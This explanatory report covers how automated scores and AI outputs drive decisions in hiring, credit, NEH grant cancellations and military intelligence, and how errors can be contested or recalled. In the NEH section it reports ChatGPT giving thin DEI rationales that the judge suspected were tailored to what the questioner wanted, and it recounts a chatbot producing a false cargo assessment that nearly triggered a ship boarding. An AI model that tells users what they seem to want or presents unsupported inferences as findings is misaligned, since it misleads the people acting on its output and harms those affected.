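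The judge threw out two additions to the case because the plaintiffs did not have permission to make them. One was FaithLinh Rowe's claim of discrimination against her as an Asian American, and the other was a theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the same procedures to hire its own staff. The judge did not decide whether either had merit.

No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate or that the tools, rather than Workday's customers, made the decisions. The plaintiffs now have to prove both. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday need not give them bias-testing data that its lawyers had selected and used (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Epstein Becker Green adds that the underlying facts about the tools' performance remain available, so the plaintiffs' experts can run their own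 tests.

Even a complete victory would not give any applicant a corrected score. Discrimination law deals with patterns across groups. If the software misreads one CV in a thousand at random, it does not break that law, and the candidates affected have no claim under it.

### When producing the score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the decision relies on contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

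For years credit bureaus could say that they did not make lending decisions. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, sells lenders a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay. A woman known in the case as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied unfavourable information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to delete what was wrong. It told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the decisions.

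In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on her case (C-634/21). It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The Court was concerned that if only the bank were treated as making the decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which had one, and the bank would have none to give.

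The ruling moves responsibility to the firm that knows how the score works, but whether it applies depends on what the recipients do with the score. A bureau may forbid customers by contract to rely on the score alone, as TransUnion did with its alerts, but this should make no difference if bank staff still follow the score almost every time. A borrower who has seen one refusal may find it difficult to prove that they do. The Court's reasoning should extend to a hiring score that an employer follows closely, but the case concerned credit and the Court did not decide that point.

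On the same day, the Court decided two related cases (C-26/22 and C-64/22) about people whom German courts had released from their remaining debts after insolvency. The public register showed such a release for six months, but SCHUFA copied the entries and kept them for three years. The Court held that a private credit bureau may not keep this information longer than the public register does. American screening companies that scrape court records face no equally simple rule.

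### What counts as an explanation

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the bureau to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, and a court found that the bureau had not done so. When she tried to have that ruling enforced, the Vienna city authorities decided that the bureau had already told her enough, so she went back to court.

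In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in her case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), that a person is entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets that standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the outcome.

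That kind of explanation is useful to someone who suspects an error. If she learns that the score would have been acceptable without two recent changes of address, she can check whether she moved twice. But she can't learn from it whether a change of address should count against her.

The bureau had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court held that a firm that claims an explanation would reveal protected information must give that information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. A national law cannot exclude access in every case that involves a business secret. A borrower therefore needs a regulator or judge willing to examine the model, and that can take years.

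The EU's revised consumer credit directive gives lenders duties of their own, under national rules that had to apply from 20 November 2026. When a lender assesses a borrower with automated processing of personal data, the borrower can ask the lender to explain the assessment and have a person review it. If the lender refuses credit because of information in a database, it must tell the borrower which database.

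### Logs, notices and the AI Act's delay

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies software that filters or evaluates job applicants, or assesses people's creditworthiness, as high-risk. It divides the duties for such software between the *provider*, the firm that develops it, and the *deployer*, the employer or lender that uses it.

| Duty | Who has it | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Both | The system records events automatically; each firm keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
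| Instructions (Article 13) | Provider | Enough information for the deployer to interpret and use the output properly |
| Notice (Article 26) | Deployer | Tell people that the system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them |
| Explanation (Article 86) | Deployer | On request, explain the system's role in an adverse decision with significant effects, and the decision's main elements |

These duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the high-risk rules for uses such as hiring and credit until 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it applies only to high-risk systems. The rules that classify those systems are among those postponed, so applicants will probably struggle to use the right before December 2027. Systems on sale before the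 start date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

The logs would be of limited use to an investigator. They are meant for tracing risks and monitoring how the system works, and the Act does not explicitly require them to show which employers received a particular person's score or profile. The six-month retention period is also short, so an applicant who begins to suspect a pattern after a year of rejections may find that the firms have lawfully deleted the records from the first six months.

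The Act also has a recall procedure, but it applies to the software. A provider that learns its system does not comply must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it and inform the deployers. The provider has no express duty to tell them which past scores were wrong or to ask them to reopen decisions.

### One applicant, two employers

Suppose an applicant, Lena, ran her own consultancy for six years. The scoring software overlooks the consultancy because it appears in a side column of her CV, so her profile shows six years out of work. One employer rejects her, and she applies to a second that uses the same scoring firm.

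| Rules | What Lena can learn | From whom | Does a correction reach the second employer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Credit Reporting Act, if it covers the score | Her report, before a rejection; her file and its recipients, on request | The employer, then the scoring firm | Yes, if it received her report in the past two years and she asks |
| US discrimination law | Evidence about the tool as a whole, through a lawsuit | The scoring firm | No, unless the case changes the tool |
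| GDPR | Her data, how the score works and who received it | The firm responsible for the data | Yes, if the scoring firm is responsible and can trace the recipients |
| AI Act, once its high-risk rules apply | The role of the software and the main elements of the decision | The employer | The Act has no such duty |

In the United States, Lena would do best if Kistler's argument succeeds. The first employer would then have to show her the report before turning her down. She could point out the missing consultancy while the job was still open, though the employer might not wait for the firm to investigate. If she later asked the firm for her file, it might give her the profile but withhold the score, because the Act exempts "risk scores or predictors" from the general right of access.

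If Eightfold's argument succeeds, what Lena can learn depends on where she lives. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring. From October 2027, Connecticut will require a more detailed notice that gives the tool's trade name, the kinds of personal data it analyses and how it assesses them, according to Epstein Becker Green. She would then at least know which firm to ask. California's privacy law already lets applicants request and correct their data, but a firm that acts only as an employer's service provider can send her back to the employer. She would then have to ask both employers, and anyone else she had applied to.

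The Workday case would help Lena only if her gap reflected something the law protects. Hughes says her own gaps came from illness, but Lena's came from a reading error.

In Germany, much depends on whether the scoring firm keeps its own profile of Lena for its own purposes, a question like the one that divides Kistler and Eightfold. If it does, the firm is responsible for the data under the GDPR. Lena can demand her profile, its sources and an explanation, and have the six years restored. The firm would then have to pass the correction on to recipients, subject to the GDPR's usual exceptions. If the firm only processes each employer's data on that employer's instructions, the employer is responsible. The first employer can correct its own file and tell anyone it passed the data to, but it has no reason to know that Lena has applied to the second.

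In that situation the second employer's profile is wrong because the same software misread the same CV in the same way, not because the first employer passed on an error. Correcting the first profile does not fix the software, and a list of everyone who received that profile would not reveal the second error. The scoring firm can prevent further errors of this kind by changing its software to read side columns. Until it does, Lena's best remedy is to change the layout of her CV, if anyone has shown her enough of the profile to see that the layout is the problem.

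## ChatGPT answers in a US government grant list

In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency that funds work in fields such as history, literature and philosophy, sent letters cancelling more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. The letters did not mention software. The grantees learned only through lawsuits, in early 2026, that an official had put short descriptions of many of their projects into ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and copied its answers into the cancellation lists.

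Three scholarly societies, led by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), sued in May 2025. The Authors Guild and seven grant holders brought a second case. On 7 May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for both groups in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, which reconstructs the process from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

### From a staff rating to a yes or no

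NEH normally takes months to decide on an award. Outside experts review the application, staff make a recommendation, a council of private citizens reviews it, and the agency's chair decides. Adam Wolfson, a senior official who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only a couple of cancelled grants, and the examples he gave involved grantees who had broken the terms.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "environmental justice", "gender ideology" and "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion, meaning efforts to include people whom institutions have tended to leave out). Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated each grant made since Joe Biden took office in January 2021 as low, medium, high or "not applicable" for its connection to these subjects. The agency canceled no grants at this stage, but Michael McDonald, then the acting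 chair, testified that the ratings were meant to identify grants it might cancel.

On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body Trump had set up in the White House, met NEH's leaders. Both men were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or judged humanities projects before joining the administration. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot" and sorted the results under headings that included "Craziest Grants". On 13 March Wolfson sent the two men the staff spreadsheet.

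Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that staff had rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each project from the spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer factually in fewer than 120 characters, starting with yes or no and then explaining briefly. He did not define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

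Fox submitted 1,162 descriptions in this way, according to ACLS, which has published the spreadsheets. McMahon does not say how many of the answers were yes. She found that DOGE marked 1,057 grants as DEI and cancelled them for that reason. Fox also marked as DEI all the grants that staff had flagged, so that figure probably includes them, and ChatGPT's share of it is unclear.

Some of the yes answers rested on very little.

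- The Boston Symphony Orchestra wanted to digitise deteriorating tapes of Boston Pops radio concerts from 1958 to 1979. ChatGPT's reason was that sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promotes diversity, equity and inclusion.
- A foundation in Albany, New York, wanted to restore the city's oldest surviving building from the Dutch colonial period. The reason was that the work would celebrate Dutch colonial culture.
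- A historian was studying how the plastics industry got cities to rewrite their building codes. ChatGPT summarised the project and added "#DEI".

ChatGPT's summaries of these projects were roughly accurate and contained no invented facts, but it put the projects in the wrong category. A reviewer who only checked the summaries against the descriptions would therefore have found little wrong. The judge suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted grounds for cancellation, and had supplied them. Nobody tested this, and ChatGPT did answer no for some projects. The wording of the question explains much of the error, since almost any museum or history book relates "at all" to inclusion when the term is undefined.

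### What the reviewers never opened

Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox looked at each grant's description, its size and whether any money remained unspent. He considered the descriptions thorough. They did not read the grant applications, NEH staff's assessments of them or the projects' websites. NEH had the full files, and the two men could have requested them.

Staff had used a scale, but the finished lists gave each grant a plain yes or no. A column headed "DEI Rationale" contained ChatGPT's sentences, which Fox had pasted in word for word, with nothing to tell McDonald where they came from. McDonald testified that he did not know anyone had used ChatGPT and did not think AI was an appropriate way to choose grants for cancellation. (An AI-written military report about a Chinese ship lost its origin too.)

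The letters to grantees left out even the rationale. They cited the President's agenda and a change in the agency's priorities, and claimed that the grant "materially fails to comply" with its terms, although nobody had checked any grantee's compliance. The Albany foundation's letter did not mention DEI, so the foundation could not have argued that a Dutch house has nothing to do with it.

McDonald tried to save some grants. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that where a rationale showed no DEI component, there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding". But he added that "it's your decision", and Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation. One of the rationales concerned a plan to digitise flap books, which are old volumes with moving paper parts. ChatGPT had credited it with "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts", which McDonald testified was a mischaracterisation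 of the grant.

McDonald also testified that he had been the final decision-maker. The judge did not accept this, partly because McDonald could not explain why some grants had survived. ACLS describes a list of grants to keep that McDonald and Wolfson had compiled, and about 40 awards from the Biden years were spared, most of them for archives such as the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein. The agency's leaders could evidently suggest exceptions, but only DOGE could take a grant off the termination list.

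Fox wrote the letters and sent them from an address outside the agency's official email system. They carried McDonald's typed signature, used with his permission. On 3 April Fox told him that 1,208 of 1,220 notices to organisations had been delivered that night. According to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the agency lost 97% of its active grants in three days.

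### How much did ChatGPT change?

Many grants would have been cancelled whether or not ChatGPT labeled them DEI. Wolfson testified that Fox and Cavanaugh widened their target from DEI to any grant that did not fit the new administration's priorities. The cancellation lists eventually included about 1,477 grants, several hundred of which had no DEI mark. The Boston Symphony would probably have lost its grant even if ChatGPT had answered sensibly.

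ChatGPT's answers supplied a written reason for cancelling grants that NEH's own staff had cleared, and they labelled those projects DEI. DOGE used that label in public on 20 May 2025, when it posted a list of cancelled grants on X, claimed $163 million in savings and promised that future money would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes". Readers would have taken the listed projects to be DEI, and nothing in the post showed that a chatbot had helped to decide this.

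### How the trail came to light

A court reviewing a federal agency's decision normally works from the administrative record, meaning everything the decision-makers considered. The government first produced 27 documents, all from NEH, and described them as complete. They did not show who had chosen the grants or by what criteria, and they contained no trace of keyword searches or AI.

In December 2025 the judge ruled that this record was incomplete and ordered the government to hand over material from DOGE and other agencies. She also allowed the plaintiffs to take depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath before trial. The government produced about 3,700 more documents in January. It withheld 96 as privileged, and in February she ordered it to produce those too, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

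The spreadsheets contained the prompt and the answers, but only Fox could testify that he had not defined DEI and had done nothing to stop ChatGPT from sorting projects by race. The plaintiffs filed the evidence in March 2026, eleven months after the cancellations, and ACLS put the exhibits and the deposition videos online.

Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, and some of their messages were lost. The societies asked the judge to penalise the government, but she refused. She assumed, without deciding, that the officials had failed to preserve evidence they should have kept. However, the plaintiffs had won without the messages, so the loss had not harmed their case, and they had not proved that anyone meant to keep evidence from them.

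Fox testified that the real work took place by email or on government phones, and Cavanaugh testified that the updates he sent on Signal had first passed through his work email. This is plausible, but nobody can check it against the Signal messages, which no longer exist. If Fox had passed on ChatGPT's answers only through Signal instead of keeping them in a spreadsheet, the grantees might never have learned of them.

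A lawsuit can recover a paper trail in this way only if it survives until a judge orders disclosure. The grantees had lost money, which gave them a clearer right to sue than the plaintiffs in *Elhady* or most of the class in Ramirez's case against TransUnion. National organisations also backed them, and the judge refused in advance to extend the disclosure deadlines. A single scholar with a $6,000 stipend would have struggled to get that far.

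In July 2025, before the disclosures, the judge temporarily suspended the cancellations because she thought the plaintiffs would probably win on free speech, but she was not yet persuaded that DOGE lacked the authority to act. McDonald's email and the testimony later persuaded her, and she ruled for the plaintiffs on that point too. By then they had also added a discrimination claim, which relied heavily on ChatGPT's rationales.

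### Whose classifications were they?

The government argued that there was no real constitutional problem because ChatGPT, not the government, had sorted the grants by viewpoint. It said Fox had used ChatGPT only to bring out the context of each grant, and that the answers were an "intermediary step".

McMahon rejected this argument. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and set the test, then adopted the answers as its reasons. Neither Fox nor the government could name a single grant where he had disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale and decided not to cancel. She compared the argument to a lawyer's blaming the software after filing a brief full of invented cases. She held that when officials adopt AI classifications as part of an official action, the classifications are the government's own for constitutional purposes.

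A rule that excused the government for sorting done by a program would be hard to defend. An agency could escape constitutional limits by handing the work to software, and the person harmed would have nobody to hold responsible, because the Constitution does not bind a chatbot. OpenAI was not a defendant, so the ruling does not address whether a supplier can also be liable, as the plaintiffs in the hiring cases argue. As in the EU's *SCHUFA* case, much depended on how closely people had followed the software.

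Fox agreed with ChatGPT's reasoning when lawyers put examples to him. One grant would have funded a documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans in the years after the Civil War. Fox testified that it counted as DEI because "It's focused on a singular race." The holding has not been tested on the harder case of an official who follows an AI answer without knowing that it was based on race, and who would have objected. The judge's wording seems to cover that official too, because it depends on adopting the answer rather than agreeing with the reason, but she did not need to decide the point.

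### What turned on AI

The plaintiffs won on four grounds, and ChatGPT mattered to them in different degrees.

| Ground | What the judge held | Part played by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Congress gave power over NEH grants to the chair, and none to DOGE | Little: Fox would have lacked authority even if he had read every application |
| Free speech: viewpoint | The government may not cancel grants for private work because of the views it sees in them | Strong evidence, though she had found the claim likely to succeed before ChatGPT entered the record |
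| Free speech: political association | It may not cancel grants because a previous administration awarded them | None |
| Equal protection | It may not choose grants by race, religion, sex or similar traits | Large: hundreds of rationales rested on such traits, alongside Fox's keywords and testimony |

ChatGPT's accuracy did not matter to the ruling on viewpoint discrimination. It labelled as DEI a collection of short fiction about the Holocaust by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union, and a history of the boarding schools where the government sent Native American children. Many people would accept that those projects have some connection with DEI, but not that the Boston Pops tapes do. The judge held that DOGE had cancelled the grants for all of them unlawfully, because it acted on the view it thought each project expressed. Cancelling grants on that basis would still have been unconstitutional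 if a better model had made the list using a careful definition of DEI.

The factual accuracy of ChatGPT's answers about individual grantees is therefore still unsettled. The ruling frees the Albany foundation from the cancellation, but no one has to correct the finding about its house.

The discrimination claim depended more on what ChatGPT wrote. It answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, on the grounds that the project would recognise their contributions. It answered no for a project in which veterans and others in West Texas would read war literature. The judge saw no relevant difference between the two projects except ethnicity. On appeal, the government could argue that its lists sorted projects by subject, not grantees by race. That argument would not help it much, because it would make this a dispute about speech, and the government lost on speech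 too.

The government's better argument was that a new administration may prefer different kinds of scholarship and that the Constitution does not require it to subsidise every viewpoint. The judge accepted this for future grants, within the limits that Congress has set. But NEH had already awarded these grants, and DOGE had cancelled them for characteristics that the law treats as reasons for support. Congress had told NEH to support work on minority and tribal cultures and to give particular regard to scholars and institutions that have "traditionally been underrepresented".

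### What the order restored

The judge ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation letters, treat them as having no legal effect and notify every affected grantee in writing. The government may not move the money elsewhere because of the cancellations, or cancel the same grants again on similar grounds. Yonas Fikre had wanted a similar assurance that he would not be put back on the No Fly List.

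The order did not require the government to pay anyone immediately. Claims for money owed under a contract with the United States generally belong in the Court of Federal Claims. The money should still exist, because the July 2025 order had already barred the government from committing it to anything else. In August 2026 the judge told the government to set aside 2.5% of the grant payments for possible lawyers' fees. The lawyers had asked for 15%, but she noted that any money held back would be unavailable for the projects.

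The remedy came late for some grantees. Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor at Pennsylvania State University, had won $60,000 for a book about a 1962 temple theft and the trade in antiquities. She says NEH required her to take a year's leave. The grant period ended on 30 April 2026, a week before the ruling. Lee Jasperse lost a fellowship at the Massachusetts Historical Society that depended on NEH money, and the order does not require the society to offer it again.

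The ruling did not restore the staff or programmes that NEH had already cut. The judge had dismissed those claims in July 2025, mainly because the plaintiffs had not shown an injury that would let them sue over the agency's overall structure. The societies appealed that August, and the appeals court refused to speed up the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. After their victory in May 2026, they were still pursuing the appeal over closed offices and abolished programmes, according to ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding*. Scholars whose grants have been restored may therefore find that NEH has fewer staff to administer the grants.

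The court order also does not require DOGE to correct its post on X, or anyone to mark the DEI labels in the spreadsheets as wrong. Other copies may exist. The American Council of Learned Societies points out that one of the January 2025 executive orders told agencies to send the White House budget office a list of grantees that had received money for DEI. It is not known whether ChatGPT's answers were used in such a list. Unlike the court in Rahinah Ibrahim's case, this one did not order a search for copies. When a museum next applies for money, an official who finds its name beside a "Yes" in an old file may not know that a court struck down the process behind that answer.

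The government appealed on 6 July 2026, and the case was still open in late August. The government's strongest argument is probably that the district court lacked jurisdiction. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court sided at least partly with the government in disputes over cancelled grants. In one of them, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who cast the deciding vote, thought that a district court probably could not hear challenges to the cancellations themselves, although it could review the policy behind them. McMahon answered that those cases rested on the general statute for challenging agency actions, while hers rested on the Constitution and on DOGE's lack of power, and that she had not ordered any payment.

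In August 2026, another appeals court drew a similar line, blocking the administration's freeze on thousands of environmental and infrastructure grants but holding that agencies cannot be forced to pay them out (Guillén, 2026, *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants*). That is a mildly good sign for an order that withdraws cancellations without requiring payment. If the government wins on jurisdiction, the judgment would lose its force, including its holding that ChatGPT's classifications are the government's own, but the spreadsheets and depositions would remain public.

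## An AI-written intelligence report and the Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. A chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Officials caught the error before anyone boarded, but aircraft were already in the air. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing unnamed sources.

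### Two prompts and a planned boarding

The analyst responsible worked for Special Operations Command Pacific, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), which quotes CNN's account. The analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and answered that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into "a standard intelligence report", which circulated within the military.

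Commanders treated the report as accurate and planned to intercept the ship. Just before the operation, officials looked into the report and found that a chatbot had helped produce it and had misidentified the cargo. They called off the boarding, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

Four people told CNN about the plan to intercept the ship, but only two said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and another source said that planes were in the air, according to Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). One person called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The second phrase is that person's guess at how China would have responded.

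The command and the Pentagon did not comment to CNN. Raw Story reports that they declined, while Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that they did not respond. CNN could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to Feng's (2026) article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*. The ship's name and owner are not public, and it is unclear whether the command disciplined anyone.

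CNN also could not find out what the ship was carrying, so it is hard to say what kind of mistake the chatbot made. It may have invented the cargo, or it may have read too much into real goods, since some valves, pumps and electronics have both civilian and nuclear uses. Anyone who opened the manifest could have spotted an invented cargo, but it might have taken an engineer to see that real goods had been misinterpreted. Brittiney V (2026), in *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification*, a post in a personal newsletter, argues that words such as "Iran" and "nuclear" made the model favour the most dramatic story, but this is a guess because the analyst's question and the chatbot's answer remain secret.

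The news story changed as other outlets copied it. According to CNN, officials examined an intelligence report that a special operations analyst had put together. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, a special operations analyst discovered that AI had generated the report. The two versions share most of their words, but a reader of the second would conclude that the analysts' own checks had worked.

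### Why the report looked reliable

An officer who receives a finished intelligence report can reasonably assume that a trained analyst read the underlying material and that someone reviewed the result. The format used to be fair evidence of that work because filling in a standard report took time and knowledge, but a chatbot can now produce a report in the same format in seconds from one unsupported sentence. Schuler writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

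Reformatting the answer also hid where it had come from. The analyst could see that it came from software known to make mistakes, but commanders up the chain saw a document from an analyst at a special operations command and could not tell that the analyst had not drawn its main conclusion. Similarly, when an official pasted ChatGPT's sentences into the NEH grant spreadsheets, readers could no longer see where the sentences had come from.

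Combining public records with intercepted signals may also have made the finding look stronger, much as two records copied from one misread hospital form can look like independent confirmation. A single chatbot inference had connected the two sources, so if that inference was wrong, neither source supported the finding.

Research that Defense One (2026) reported in March may help explain why the analyst missed the error. Researchers at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results, and rely on the models' judgement even when they know it is wrong. They called this "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper found that chatbots' tendency to agree with users gives people false confidence.

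Neither finding explains what the commanders did. They thought they were trusting a colleague, so training them to be wary of AI would not have helped unless something in the report had indicated that AI was involved.

### The rules on sources and confidence

American intelligence agencies have written standards meant to prevent this kind of mistake. A 2004 law required the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is objective and uses proper methods. The resulting standards date from 2007, and the director last approved them in June 2023, according to ODNI's page on the *IC Analytic Standards*.

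Two ODNI directives are relevant to the ship case. *ICD 203* requires analysts to describe their sources and methods, explain how uncertain they are, and separate the evidence from their own judgements. Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires them to cite the sources behind a report.

| Requirement | What commanders would have learned | Would it have exposed the error? |
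|---|---|---|
| Express uncertainty (203) | How sure the writer claimed to be | Probably not |
| Separate evidence from judgement (203) | That the nuclear cargo was an inference | Not directly, but it would have invited questions |
| Describe the method (203) | That a chatbot had made the inference | It would have given them a reason to check |
| Cite sources (206) | Which manifest data and intercepts lay behind the finding | Yes, if someone opened them and understood the goods |

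Directive 206 would have been the most reliable check, because it gives readers what they need to go back to the underlying intelligence, as the officials eventually did. The method requirement in Directive 203 would have been the next most reliable. It would have revealed the chatbot's role, which should have been enough to make a careful commander ask for the manifest.

The rule on uncertainty would have helped less. Directive 203 ties words to probabilities, so "likely" means 55% to 80% and "almost certain" means 95% to 99%. The scale depends on a person weighing the evidence before choosing a word. A chatbot that has learned the style of intelligence reports can write "almost certain" without anyone having made an estimate, and readers would then mistake an invented probability for a considered one.

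Citations can also fail, because chatbots can invent references and a real reference helps only if someone opens it. ODNI's directive *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) calls for citations that let readers find and retrieve the sources. It also calls for "tearlines", versions of a report at a lower classification that protect sensitive sources and methods. Someone who received only a tearline might have been unable to see the intercepts and would have had to ask the issuer about them.

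The directives may not have applied to this report. They cover the intelligence community as a 1947 law defines it, plus any other bodies that the president or senior officials designate, and it is unclear whether that includes the analyst's command. Directive 206 covers only the products that each agency designates in consultation with ODNI, according to Pangea Research's *Show Your Work*. An urgent report written during a war could easily fall outside that group.

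### What an AI label would have to show

Neither directive explains how analysts should document their use of an AI tool, according to Pangea Research. A companion standard, ICS 206-01, does so for open-source intelligence, which draws on public and commercially available information. ODNI issued it in 2017 and updated it in 2024. Jason Barrett, the community's senior official for open-source intelligence, called the guidance the "first of several updates" in GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*. The standard might have covered the public information that the chatbot used, but the conclusion was also based on secret intercepts.

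The Pentagon's principles require its AI systems to be traceable and make personnel responsible for exercising judgement over their use. In September, CNN reported that organisations were still using different tools and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that there were no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when the military selects targets.

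Labelling every such document "AI-assisted" would probably not help for long. If analysts use chatbots to translate, summarise and lay out their work, almost every report will carry the label and readers will stop noticing it. The analyst in this case used AI both to identify the cargo and to format the report, but a commander needed to know only about the identification. A useful label would therefore name the step the software performed and include the question it was given and its answer. The label would also have to stay with the finding when the report is summarised. A typed note is lost when someone retypes the finding, which signed provenance records are meant to prevent.

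### Did anyone need the answer that fast?

Officials defend the rapid spread of these tools mainly on grounds of speed, saying the United States must not fall behind China or another adversary that might stay ahead in a war. The Jerusalem Post reports that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released a strategy to give AI models to three million civilian and military staff "at all classification levels".

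Some evidence suggests that the tools save time. OODA Loop's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* describes Marines aboard ships who used generative AI to analyse thousands of foreign articles, reports, images and videos. Two officers said this was far faster than doing it by hand. Adversaries use such tools too. Schuler notes that a week before CNN's story, the AI company Anthropic said it had disrupted an Iran-linked user who was tracking US naval forces with its Claude models.

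The Marines' example is about sorting and translating, where a person can read the result before anyone acts on it. Deciding that a ship carries nuclear parts and sending armed people to it needs a stricter check. There was probably time for one here, since a cargo ship covers perhaps 15 to 20 nautical miles in an hour. The officials took a closer look before the boarding, and doing so a few hours earlier might have kept the planes on the ground. The argument for speed is stronger when the target is a mobile missile launcher that can disappear within minutes, although a wrong identification is then also harder to catch.

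Shen Yi of Fudan University in Shanghai told the Global Times that the danger comes from putting speed ahead of verification. He wants China and the United States to set up ways to keep technical failures from becoming security crises, without sharing their military models. The Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and has an interest in making the American military look reckless, but the proposal addresses a real gap, because the ship's crew and owner could not contest a secret report. A direct line between the two governments would have let American officials ask about the cargo, though they would still have needed to decide whether to believe the answer.

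### The copies that remain

Cancelling the operation did not delete the report from recipients' files. It is not publicly known whether the command recalled the report or anyone checked that recipients had marked their copies as false. An officer who read the report but never heard why the boarding was cancelled may still think the ship carried nuclear parts.

Software could also bring the error back. The chatbot had drawn on intelligence in government holdings. If those holdings now include the false report, a later query about the ship or its owner could retrieve it, and the answer would cite what looks like an official finding.

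American intelligence has failed to recall a false report before, in a case that did not involve AI. In May 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency issued a notice that an Iraqi defector who had described mobile biological weapons facilities was a fabricator. His claims still appeared in the national estimate of Iraq's weapons that October and in Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations in February 2003. A presidential commission found in 2005 that the agency's human intelligence service had no procedure for reissuing a fabricator's earlier reports with a warning or a recall notice.

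## Technical ways to withdraw a judgment that has been copied

The Defense Intelligence Agency had no procedure for recalling the fabricator's reports, but engineers and publishers have built such procedures for other kinds of copied statements. Two of these, the withdrawal of websites' security certificates and the retraction of scientific papers, have been in use long enough for researchers to measure how well they work.

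### Four mechanisms

An issuer can recall an assessment if it keeps a log of everyone who received it. The issuer gives each assessment a reference number and, after a correction, sends everyone in the log a notice quoting that number. Each recipient then has to find the entry in its own files, correct it, forward the notice to anyone it supplied and confirm that it has done so. The judge in Rahinah Ibrahim's case ordered much of this work to be done manually for her records alone.

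With look-up at the source, the recipient stores a reference number instead of the judgment. Before refusing a payment, a clerk or a program sends the number to the issuer and gets the current answer, so a correction takes effect for every recipient at once. Recipients need a connection to the issuer and permission to use it, and they must check every time and not record the answer.

An expiry date works without any contact between the issuer and recipients. The issuer puts a date on the assessment, after which recipients must ignore it or request a new one. Even a copy the issuer has lost track of then lapses, provided the date was copied too and the holder obeys it.

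A signed record is a file that holds the assessment together with its provenance and a note of whether the person disputes it. The issuer signs the file with a secret key, and nobody without that key can produce the same signature. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if somebody has altered the file, for example by deleting the words "low confidence". This works only if recipients keep the whole file instead of retyping its conclusion, and if their software checks the signature.

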